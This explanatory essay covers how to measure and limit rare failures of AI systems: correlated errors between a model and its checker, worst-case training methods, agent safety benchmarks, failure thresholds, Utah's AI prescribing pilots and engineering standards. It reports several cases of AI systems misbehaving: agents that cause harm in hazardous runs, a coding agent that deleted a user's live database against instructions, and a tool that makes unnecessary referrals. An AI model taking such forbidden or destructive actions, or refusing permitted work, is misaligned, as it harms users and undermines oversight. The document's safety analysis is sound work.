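A different model may catch mistakes that the first one makes every time. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes a way to check for them with little compute. A second model reads the answer, and software calculates how probable the answer's words are according to that model. Very improbable answers go to a person or a stronger model. The check doesn't require repeated sampling or known correct answers.

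It is tempting to multiply the two error rates. If the assistant fails on 5% of questions and the checker misses 10% of failures, the product is 0.5%. That is correct only if the checker is equally good on the questions where the assistant does badly. If the assistant fails on question $i$ with probability $p_i$ and the checker misses such a failure with probability $m_i$, the combined failure rate is

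$$\overline{p\,m} = \bar p\,\bar m + \text{Cov}(p, m)$$

where the bars are averages over questions. The covariance is positive when both models struggle with the same questions.

For example, suppose that 10% of questions concern obscure drugs.

| | Share of questions | Assistant fails | Checker misses a failure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common drugs | 90% | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Obscure drugs | 10% | 41% | 55% | 22.6% |
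| Average | | 5% | 10% | 2.3% |

The combined rate is more than four times the product. A developer who planted mistakes evenly across the questions would conclude that the checker misses 10% of mistakes, but it misses 46% of the mistakes the assistant actually makes.

Models are likely to share weaknesses because developers train them on similar data. Hägele and colleagues note evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models get larger, and all 34 models in the clinical study mentioned earlier got the same question wrong. According to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), each extra sample multiplies the error rate by roughly the same small factor if errors are independent, but extra samples bring no gain if errors are perfectly correlated. The same logic applies to checkers.

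A fixed rule, such as a lookup in a database of drug interactions, is less likely to share a model's mistakes. It has its own gaps, such as a foreign brand name missing from the database, and it fails on those every time. But such a gap doesn't make the model more likely to fail on the same question, unless the model also has trouble recognising the name.

A checker that can replace answers can also do harm. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) calls replacing a wrong answer with a correct one a rescue, and the reverse a regression, and recommends counting the two separately. A checker with 20 rescues and 15 regressions has the same net benefit as one with five rescues and no regressions, but it gives 15 people bad advice they would not otherwise have received. A safety case is simpler if the checker can only block an answer or call a person.

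### Training for the worst sample

Voting and checking add work to every answer, whereas training happens once. A common training method for reasoning models is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to a question, and training makes each answer more likely if it scored above the group's average and less likely if it scored below.

*Beyond High-Entropy Exploration* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) changed which parts of an answer this training affects. Its method, LESS, looks for stretches of text that the model wrote with little uncertainty about each next token. Training then reinforces stretches that appear only in correct answers, discourages those that appear only in wrong answers, and ignores those that appear in both. It reinforces a stretch more strongly when more of the correct answers share it, and discourages a stretch more strongly when more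 of the wrong answers share it.

| Model | Average accuracy, GRPO | Average accuracy, LESS | Worst-of-32, GRPO | Worst-of-32, LESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.8 | 41.1 | 6.8 | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.9 | 47.7 | 13.4 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.9 | 42.9 | 10.3 | 11.1 |

On the two models specialised in mathematics, worst-of-32 rose by 6.1 and 7.8 points, much more than the average did. On the general model, it rose by only 0.8 points, less than the average did. Even the best-scoring model got at least one of 32 answers wrong on nearly four fifths of the problems. The evaluation temperature was 0.1, so the scores would probably be lower at the usual setting of 1. All three models are small and old, and the training and tests covered only mathematics.

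A method can raise the worst-of-k score by improving the model overall, without targeting the worst samples. For example, the training change in Zhang and colleagues' *CARM* raised worst-of-16 by 2.78 points over the most similar method, but raised the average by 3.47.

In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) target the worst outcomes directly. They built SafeTask, a set of 1,295 tasks in which an agent receives a harmless request, but a hidden hazard is present in about 12% of runs on average. For instance, an agent asked to free up disk space might delete files that the user still needs. The agent can avoid harm by checking first, but each check slightly reduces its reward.

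Suppose that acting directly earns a reward of 1 in 90% of runs and −0.5 in the rest, while checking first always earns 0.8. The average reward for acting directly is 0.85, so ordinary training teaches the agent to skip the check. TAP replaces the average with a measure that gives bad outcomes more weight:

$$\mathcal{R}_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta r}\right], \qquad \beta < 0$$

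With $\beta = -2$, acting directly is worth only 0.47 and checking is still worth 0.8, so checking is the better choice. In practice, TAP first rescales the rewards within each group of runs. Without this step, the extra weight on bad outcomes fades as training makes the runs more alike.

The table shows how often agents caused harm in SafeTask runs where the hazard was present.

| Model | Before training | After GRPO | After TAP |
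|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6% | 99.7% | 66.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 84.8% | 99.3% | 81.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78.9% | 99.0% | 56.9% |

Ordinary training with GRPO made every model more dangerous. Multiplying the penalties by eight hardly helped, because GRPO rescales the rewards and cancels most of the increase. Qwen still caused harm in 94.3% of hazardous runs. TAP reduced harm in every case and barely affected how often Qwen finished safe tasks. For Qwen, the chance of at least one harmful run in 16 fell from 87.0% with GRPO to 59.8% with TAP. On a second benchmark, Qwen learned to ask for permission almost every time, and its violations fell from 31.2% to zero. But on SafeTask, Qwen still caused harm in two thirds of hazardous runs after TAP training, so TAP is far from sufficient for an agent with access to valuable files.

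*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) optimises a related objective, the average result across a chosen share of the worst outcomes, and lets the developer adjust that share after training. The resulting model performs slightly worse than models trained separately for each setting.

All of these methods can learn only from failures that occur during training. If a model fails on a prompt once in 1,000 samples and each group has eight samples, fewer than 1% of that prompt's groups will contain a failure. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) addresses this by sampling low-scoring answers more often during training. This helps with rare failures that receive low scores, but if the scoring system rewards a mistake, training makes it more common.

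### Deterministic inference

With routines like those from Thinking Machines Lab, a model always gives exactly the same answer to the same prompt. This is useful for audits because an investigator can replay the answer that harmed a patient, and a developer can confirm that a fix works on the prompt that failed.

Determinism fixes one draw for each prompt, which does not make the answers better. Suppose an assistant has a 5% chance of failing on every prompt. If the fixed answers are no better than typical samples, the deterministic version always fails on about 5% of prompts and never fails on the rest. The average score stays at 95%, but the worst-of-20 score rises from 36% to 95%, although patients are no safer. Determinism turns intermittent failures into systematic ones, so voting and disagreement checks can no longer detect them.

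Even when repeating a prompt always gives the same answer, any change to the prompt produces a new sample. A patient who writes "sore back" may get the warning when one who writes "back pain" does not. If the software puts the date in the prompt, the same question could pass one day and fail the next. An attacker who can no longer get a new answer by repeating a prompt can add a space and try again. A tester should use the runs to try many different wordings, since repeating one wording reveals nothing new.

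### Agents and irreversible actions

A patient can ignore a bad answer and ask again, but an agent's action takes effect at once. Dong and colleagues mention a coding agent that deleted a user's live database even though the user had told it not to change any code without approval, and no later sample could restore the data. Hägele and colleagues similarly note that averaging is impractical when nobody can undo an action's effects.

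Any vote therefore has to come before the action. The software can ask the agent for its next step several times without carrying it out, and go ahead only if the proposals match. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that in 1,140 runs of 19 tasks by six models, agents usually chose the same tools in the same order, but the details they entered varied. For an airline agent, three proposals might all be refunds but for different amounts, so the software must compare the amounts as well as the type of action. To limit the number of extra model calls, a developer can reserve this check for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions.

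Samples taken just before the action share the same earlier steps. If the agent misread the booking in its second step, all of its later proposals may contain the same wrong refund. The study found that runs tend to diverge early, so comparing complete runs in a simulated copy of the system would catch more of these mistakes, but this takes more computation and needs a realistic copy.

Agreement between samples also gives no protection when they all lack the same information. The untrained Qwen model caused harm in 91.6% of hazardous SafeTask runs, mostly because it did not check before acting. If that rate applied to every task, a majority vote of three samples would raise it to 98%. Having the agent inspect files before deleting them would prevent far more harm than having it vote on the deletion.

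## How developers and auditors can set thresholds

No method removes every failure, so a developer has to decide how many are acceptable and state a limit that others can check. Vague limits have been a problem in AI. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reviews criticism of the policies in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set out which dangerous abilities would trigger extra precautions. OpenAI's policy at the time referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, which reasonable observers could interpret differently. Pistillo quotes British government advice to define thresholds through "specific, testable observations", so that people with the same information would agree on whether a system had crossed one.

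### Working backwards from harm

A developer can set a testable limit by deciding how many failures would be tolerable, then working back to a failure probability. The table shows this calculation for a hypothetical clinical tool that answers doctors' questions about medicines.

| Step | In the example |
|---|---|
| Define a serious failure | An answer that could cause death or lasting injury if a doctor followed it |
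| Estimate exposure | 200,000 answers a year |
| Fix a tolerable number of failures | Two a year on average |
| Derive the permitted $p$ | 2 / 200,000, or 1 in 100,000 |
| Choose k | The number of times one person can ask the same question |
| Choose the number of test runs | About 300,000 with no serious failure, or 474,000 with at most one |
| Set rules for release, monitoring and withdrawal | Written down before the test begins |

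Statistics can't determine how many of these mistakes are tolerable, because that is a value judgement. One reasonable guide is how many doctors would make without the tool. Two mistakes in 200,000 questions would be a large improvement if doctors with reference books would make 20 on the same questions, but hard to defend if they would make none. A developer has a commercial reason to prefer a loose limit, so the hospital or a regulator should have the final say.

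It also matters whether two serious failures a year is an average or a maximum. A tool that averages two will have three or more in about 32% of years. For a 95% chance of no more than two in a given year, the average would need to be 0.82, which means a $p$ of about 1 in 245,000 and a test of roughly 730,000 runs with no serious failures.

The figure of 300,000 comes from the rule of three, and it assumes independent runs on questions that resemble real ones. A test that permits no failures will often reject a good tool. A tool whose true $p$ is one in a million, a tenth of the limit, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300,000 runs. If the developer plans for 474,000 runs and permits one failure, the chance of rejecting this tool falls to 8%, while a tool exactly at the limit still has only a 5% chance of passing. The developer has to choose between the two tests in advance,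 because extending a test after a failure gives a bad tool a second chance to pass.

Either test requires more answers than the tool gives in a year of real use. Pharmacists would need 10,000 hours to grade 300,000 answers at two minutes each. Few developers of a clinical tool will do this, so most will have to lower the requirement on the model itself.

### What an independent check changes

If a separate check, such as a database of drug interactions, catches 99% of serious failures before a doctor sees them, the model can fail 100 times as often, or once in 1,000 answers. About 3,000 runs without a serious failure are then enough to show that the model meets this limit. But the developer also has to show that the check misses no more than 1% of failures, which by the same arithmetic takes about 300 failures, all of them caught.

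| Share of failures the check catches | Permitted $p$ for the model | Clean runs of the model | Failures the check must catch without a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | None |
| 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 |
| 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 300 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 100 | 300 | 3,000 |

The 300 failures should be the model's own mistakes, not planted ones. But a model that fails once in 1,000 answers would have to generate about 300,000 answers to produce them, and the developer was trying to avoid a test that large. In practice, the developer can instead collect failures from older versions of the model, or from questions known to be difficult, and argue that they resemble the current model's mistakes. That argument will probably be the weakest part of the safety case. Each of the two statistical claims also has a 5% chance of error, so the confidence that both hold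 could be as low as 90%.

The developer also needs to show that the check runs on every answer, that the tool withholds answers when the check is out of service, and that a competent person reviews the answers it blocks. If the check wrongly blocks 1% of good answers, the hospital will have to review about 2,000 false alarms a year. Staff who see ten false alarms for every real one may start approving blocked answers without reading them.

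### Choosing k

A worst-of-k threshold can look much stricter than it is. Suppose a hospital demands a 95% chance that ten samples of a question all succeed. For a single question, the permitted failure probability is

$$p = 1 - 0.95^{1/10} \approx 0.5\%$$

If every question were at this limit, the clinical tool would produce about 1,000 serious failures a year, 500 times the tolerable number. There could be even more if the 95% is an average over questions, because a tool that always fails on 5% of questions and never on the others has the same score and would produce 10,000 failures a year. So a worst-of-k threshold can't replace a limit on the average $p$, but it is useful for limiting what can happen when the same person asks again.

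k should match the number of answers one person can realistically get to one question. For a doctor who reads a single answer and acts on it, k is 1. If the software has a button for a new answer, some doctors will press it until they see the advice they were hoping for, so a k of 3 or 5 is more realistic. Agents can also retry automatically, which Broadwater mentions as one way rare failures build up. If an agent makes up to three attempts at every step, its exposure to them may be three times the estimate based on the number of customer requests.

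The number of tries an attacker gets, k, depends on the company's limits. If the company blocks an account after 20 refused requests, someone with five accounts gets 100 tries. The permitted failure probability per try is inversely proportional to the number of tries, so reducing the tries from 1,000 to 100 helps as much as making the model fail one-tenth as often, and it is usually much easier.

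### Separate limits for severe failures

A single limit on all failures would be too strict for trivial mistakes or too loose for fatal ones. The clinical tool might have these three limits.

| Type of failure | Tolerable number a year | Permitted $p$ | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious: could cause death or lasting injury | 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Moderate: could lead to extra treatment but no lasting harm | 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
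| Minor: incomplete or confusing | 10,000 | 1 in 20 | 60 |

Combining the table's limits into one weighted score could allow more serious failures than the separate limits do. To measure the harm from an agent's rule violations, Rabanser and colleagues count a low-severity violation as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. With those weights, the limits add up to 2,602 points a year, so a tool with 2,602 serious failures and no others would get the same score. They avoid this kind of trade-off by treating any deterioration in safety as a hard constraint that good results elsewhere cannot offset.

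Even a separate limit for serious failures applies to an average over questions, so a permitted $p$ of 1 in 100,000 would allow the tool to fail every time on a question that doctors ask only twice a year. The developer could also list the 100 questions on which a wrong answer is most likely to kill someone and run each one 300 times. If none of the 30,000 runs fails, the failure probability on each question is probably below 1%.

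In customer service, averages are often acceptable because many failures only cost money and the company can correct them. Suppose an airline's agent handles 50,000 booking changes a month and gets the refund wrong in 1% of them, by $80 on average. The airline can weigh the $40,000 of monthly errors against what it saves on staff. Showing one customer another's passport details is different because the airline cannot undo it. If the airline tolerates one such disclosure a year, the permitted $p$ is 1 in 600,000. Denying the agent access to passport details would be wiser than testing to demonstrate such a low rate.

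### Release, monitoring and withdrawal

A developer who can't afford 300,000 runs can release the tool gradually. By the rule of three, if $n$ runs were clean and the developer tolerates $T$ serious failures in the next stage, the number of answers that the tool can give in that stage is

$$N \approx \frac{T\,n}{3}$$

If a developer tolerates two failures, 3,000 runs without a failure justify about 2,000 answers, and 30,000 justify about 20,000. Answers from one stage can count as runs towards the next only if someone competent reviews them. The tolerated failures add up across stages, so four stages with two each could mean eight failures.

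After release, checking a random sample of answers may not reveal rare failures in time. If pharmacists review 5% of the clinical tool's answers, they read 10,000 a year. If the serious failure rate rose to ten times the limit, they would still have a 37% chance of seeing no serious failures all year, even though the tool would produce about 20. Reviewing the answers that an independent check blocks gives a faster warning. If the model fails once in 1,000 answers, pharmacists will confirm about four real failures a week this way, and they would notice within a month or so if that number doubled. These reviews would not reveal a new type of failure that the check misses, so the hospital also needs an easy way for doctors to report mistakes.

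A natural rule for withdrawal is to suspend the tool after the third serious failure in a year. A tool exactly at its limit would have about a one-in-three chance of suspension each year, compared with about 0.1% for a tool with a true $p$ of one in a million. The rule therefore encourages the developer to stay well below the limit. It should also allow for unreported failures. If doctors report one serious failure in five, three reports mean about 15 failures.

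Changes such as a new model version, a different reasoning setting, a new group of patients or growth in use should trigger a new test even when nothing has gone wrong. If use doubles to 400,000 answers a year and the tolerable number stays at two, the permitted $p$ halves and the old test is no longer large enough.

An auditor should ask for the limits as they stood before the test, the number of successes on each question, and the results of any earlier tests the system failed. It is also worth drawing some questions the developer has never seen.

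### Utah's prescribing pilots

Since October 2026, Nolla Health's AI system has been issuing first prescriptions for acne to adults in Utah, in a one-year pilot. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards. Later, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

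ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which quotes the company, differs on some details. In that account, two physicians independently approve each prescription in the first stage, and the final stage includes a monthly 10% sample and a review of every case with a side effect or an escalation. Before each new stage, the company must reach 95% agreement with physicians, have no serious adverse events and get written approval from the state.

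If the first 100 cases contain no serious errors, the true rate of such errors is probably below 3%. That is weak evidence for letting the system prescribe without prior approval, since a 3% rate would mean about 15 serious errors among the next 500 patients. If the first 500 cases contain none, the rate is probably below 0.6%. A system with a true rate of 1% would have a 37% chance of making no serious errors in 100 cases, but less than a 1% chance of making none in 500.

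These numbers would be far too small for a drug like warfarin, but they are more defensible here because the system can do little damage. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that the system offers only topical treatments, excludes severe acne, and selects from preapproved treatment plans instead of writing its own. These restrictions probably protect patients more than the first 100 reviews do.

Requiring 95% agreement over 100 cases is also a noisy test. Nolla Health says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in earlier cases. A system with a true agreement rate of exactly 96% would have about a one-in-five chance of falling below 95%, and one with a true rate of 92% would have about an 18% chance of reaching 95%.

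The pilot also runs each patient's case only once, so it measures the average and can't show whether the same patient would get a different prescription on another try. The company could check this at little cost by rerunning each stored questionnaire and face scan 20 times without issuing any prescriptions. For 500 patients, this would take 10,000 extra runs, and physicians would need to review only the cases where the treatment changed.

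Utah has set higher thresholds elsewhere. The company Legion is developing a system to renew prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the system must agree with physicians on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. This allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. Whatever its agreement rate, the system must also pass the case to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or a severe side effect.

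A third pilot suggests that such high agreement may be hard to reach for reasons unrelated to safety. The company Doctronic renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs. ICT&Health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of its renewal decisions, and with 97% after a second physician's review. According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with the system about as often as with each other. If so, a single human doctor might also fail a 98% threshold. An agreement rate reflects disagreement among doctors as well as the system's mistakes, so the severity of each disagreement is more informative. Doctronic classified the disagreements as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

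That status report also shows that, after about three months, the regulator still required a clinician to authorise every Doctronic renewal, even though nobody had reported a serious incident. An outside team had found possible weaknesses in how the system handled users who tried to trick it, and agreement rates on honest requests would not reveal these.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the rules for monitoring and withdrawal. Every month, Doctronic must report how many prescription renewals its system approved and denied, and how often physicians agreed with each kind of decision. Reporting approvals and denials separately is sensible because wrongly renewing a drug and wrongly refusing one cause different kinds of harm. The company must also report any harm it learns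 about, and the state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. This gives the state more freedom than a fixed limit would, but it means the company and its patients can't predict what would stop the pilot.

### Failure targets in other industries

Engineers have used numerical failure targets for decades. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. The standard sets targets differently for systems that rarely have to act, such as an emergency shutdown, and for systems in frequent or continuous use.

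| | Chance of dangerous failure per use, if used at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if used more often |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 limit as $10^{-5}$, but that is the lower end of the range for rarely used systems. The standard requires only that their probability of failure be below $10^{-4}$.

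The choice of column matters. The clinical tool's permitted $p$ of 1 in 100,000 looks as good as SIL 4 in the first column, but the tool answers 200,000 questions a year, so it belongs in the second. At that volume, it would have about two serious failures a year, or $2.3 \times 10^{-4}$ per hour, which is 23 times the limit even for SIL 1. A developer who advertised "SIL 4 reliability" based on the first column would mislead its customers.

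Aviation regulators also set limits per hour. The limit is one in a billion for failures that would destroy a large passenger aircraft, about one in ten million for "hazardous" failures, which may kill a few people on board, and one in 100,000 for "major" ones, which make the crew's job much harder. Developers and auditors would do well to copy the use of a separate limit for each level of severity.

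The numbers do not transfer well to language models. In both industries they mostly describe hardware, whose parts wear out at rates engineers can measure. Neither industry uses testing to show that its software meets such a target. Engineers instead follow strict methods for specifying, writing and reviewing the software, and the methods are stricter where a failure would do more harm. Nobody has equivalent methods for training a language model. Aircraft designers must also ensure that no single failure can destroy the aircraft, however unlikely that failure is. An AI developer can adopt that rule today by having a person or a separate check intervene before any single answer can harm someone.

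### What laws and standards require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Developers must state their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example by having backups.

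The most natural reading of "throughout their lifecycle" is that performance should not decline over time. The words about inconsistencies within a system could also cover variation between samples, since a system that randomly gives one patient in twenty dangerous advice is not performing consistently. The article does not set a value of k, a number of runs or a maximum failure rate. AI in medical devices that need an outside body's approval counts as high-risk, but most customer service assistants do not.

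These rules were originally due to apply from August 2026 to the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from August 2027 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. The framework defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. This definition fits worst-of-k testing well, but the framework leaves the number of runs and the acceptable failure rate to each organisation.

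Utah's pilots also leave federal questions open. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Utah's agreement with Nolla Health, waives some state rules but no federal ones, and under its terms the waiver is not an endorsement. It also prevents the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm from the system's outputs. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the system is a medical device that needs Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review.

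### The Princeton proposals and the objections to thresholds

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton propose that organisations require a minimum level of consistency and safety before they move an agent from a closed pilot into real use, and make the requirements stricter as the agent gains autonomy. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, yet unacceptable if it works alone. They think this is why so many programmers adopted AI coding assistants despite their mistakes. They also recommend repeating the tests after release, because databases and tools change, and investigating incidents as other safety-critical industries do.

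A minimum consistency score works best for catching obviously erratic agents early. On one such scale, an agent that completes a task 97.4% of the time scores 0.9 for that task, even though it fails about one run in 38. An organisation would still need a separate limit for severe failures.

In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, reliability improved much less than accuracy as models became more capable. They consider the objection that capability gains will make models reliable enough without separate effort. Better models do make fewer mistakes, but companies also use them more often and with less supervision. If $p$ falls to a tenth of its value and the number of answers grows tenfold, the expected number of failures stays the same. If capability gains are enough, a threshold adds little work beyond the testing, because the new model will pass.

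Another objection is that people sometimes want variety. Someone who asks for ten story ideas does not want the same idea ten times. Rabanser and colleagues accept that similar steps in every run may be undesirable in creative work, and they suggest leaving step similarity out of the score in such cases. A threshold on failures mostly avoids the problem because it restricts only failures. Ten differently worded answers to the warfarin question can all pass if each contains the warning.

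There is a real risk that developers will game the scores, because the easiest way to avoid dangerous advice is to give none. A clinical tool that refers every question to a pharmacist has no serious failures and a perfect worst-of-k score, but it is useless. Developers therefore also need to set a limit on unnecessary refusals. In the Doctronic pilot, clinicians considered 69% of the system's referrals to doctors appropriate, so nearly a third were probably unnecessary. That may be acceptable for the sake of safety at an early stage, but without a limit the share could grow, and nobody looking only at serious failures would notice.

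Anyone who sets a minimum consistency score also needs to set a minimum success rate, because a model that fails every time is perfectly consistent. Developers may also train a model on questions like those in the test, which raises its score more than its actual reliability. Keeping the questions secret makes this harder, but a developer who runs the test often enough will learn what is on it. Rabanser and colleagues warn that companies could use good reliability scores to justify releasing a system too early, and argue that passing should be necessary for release but never sufficient.
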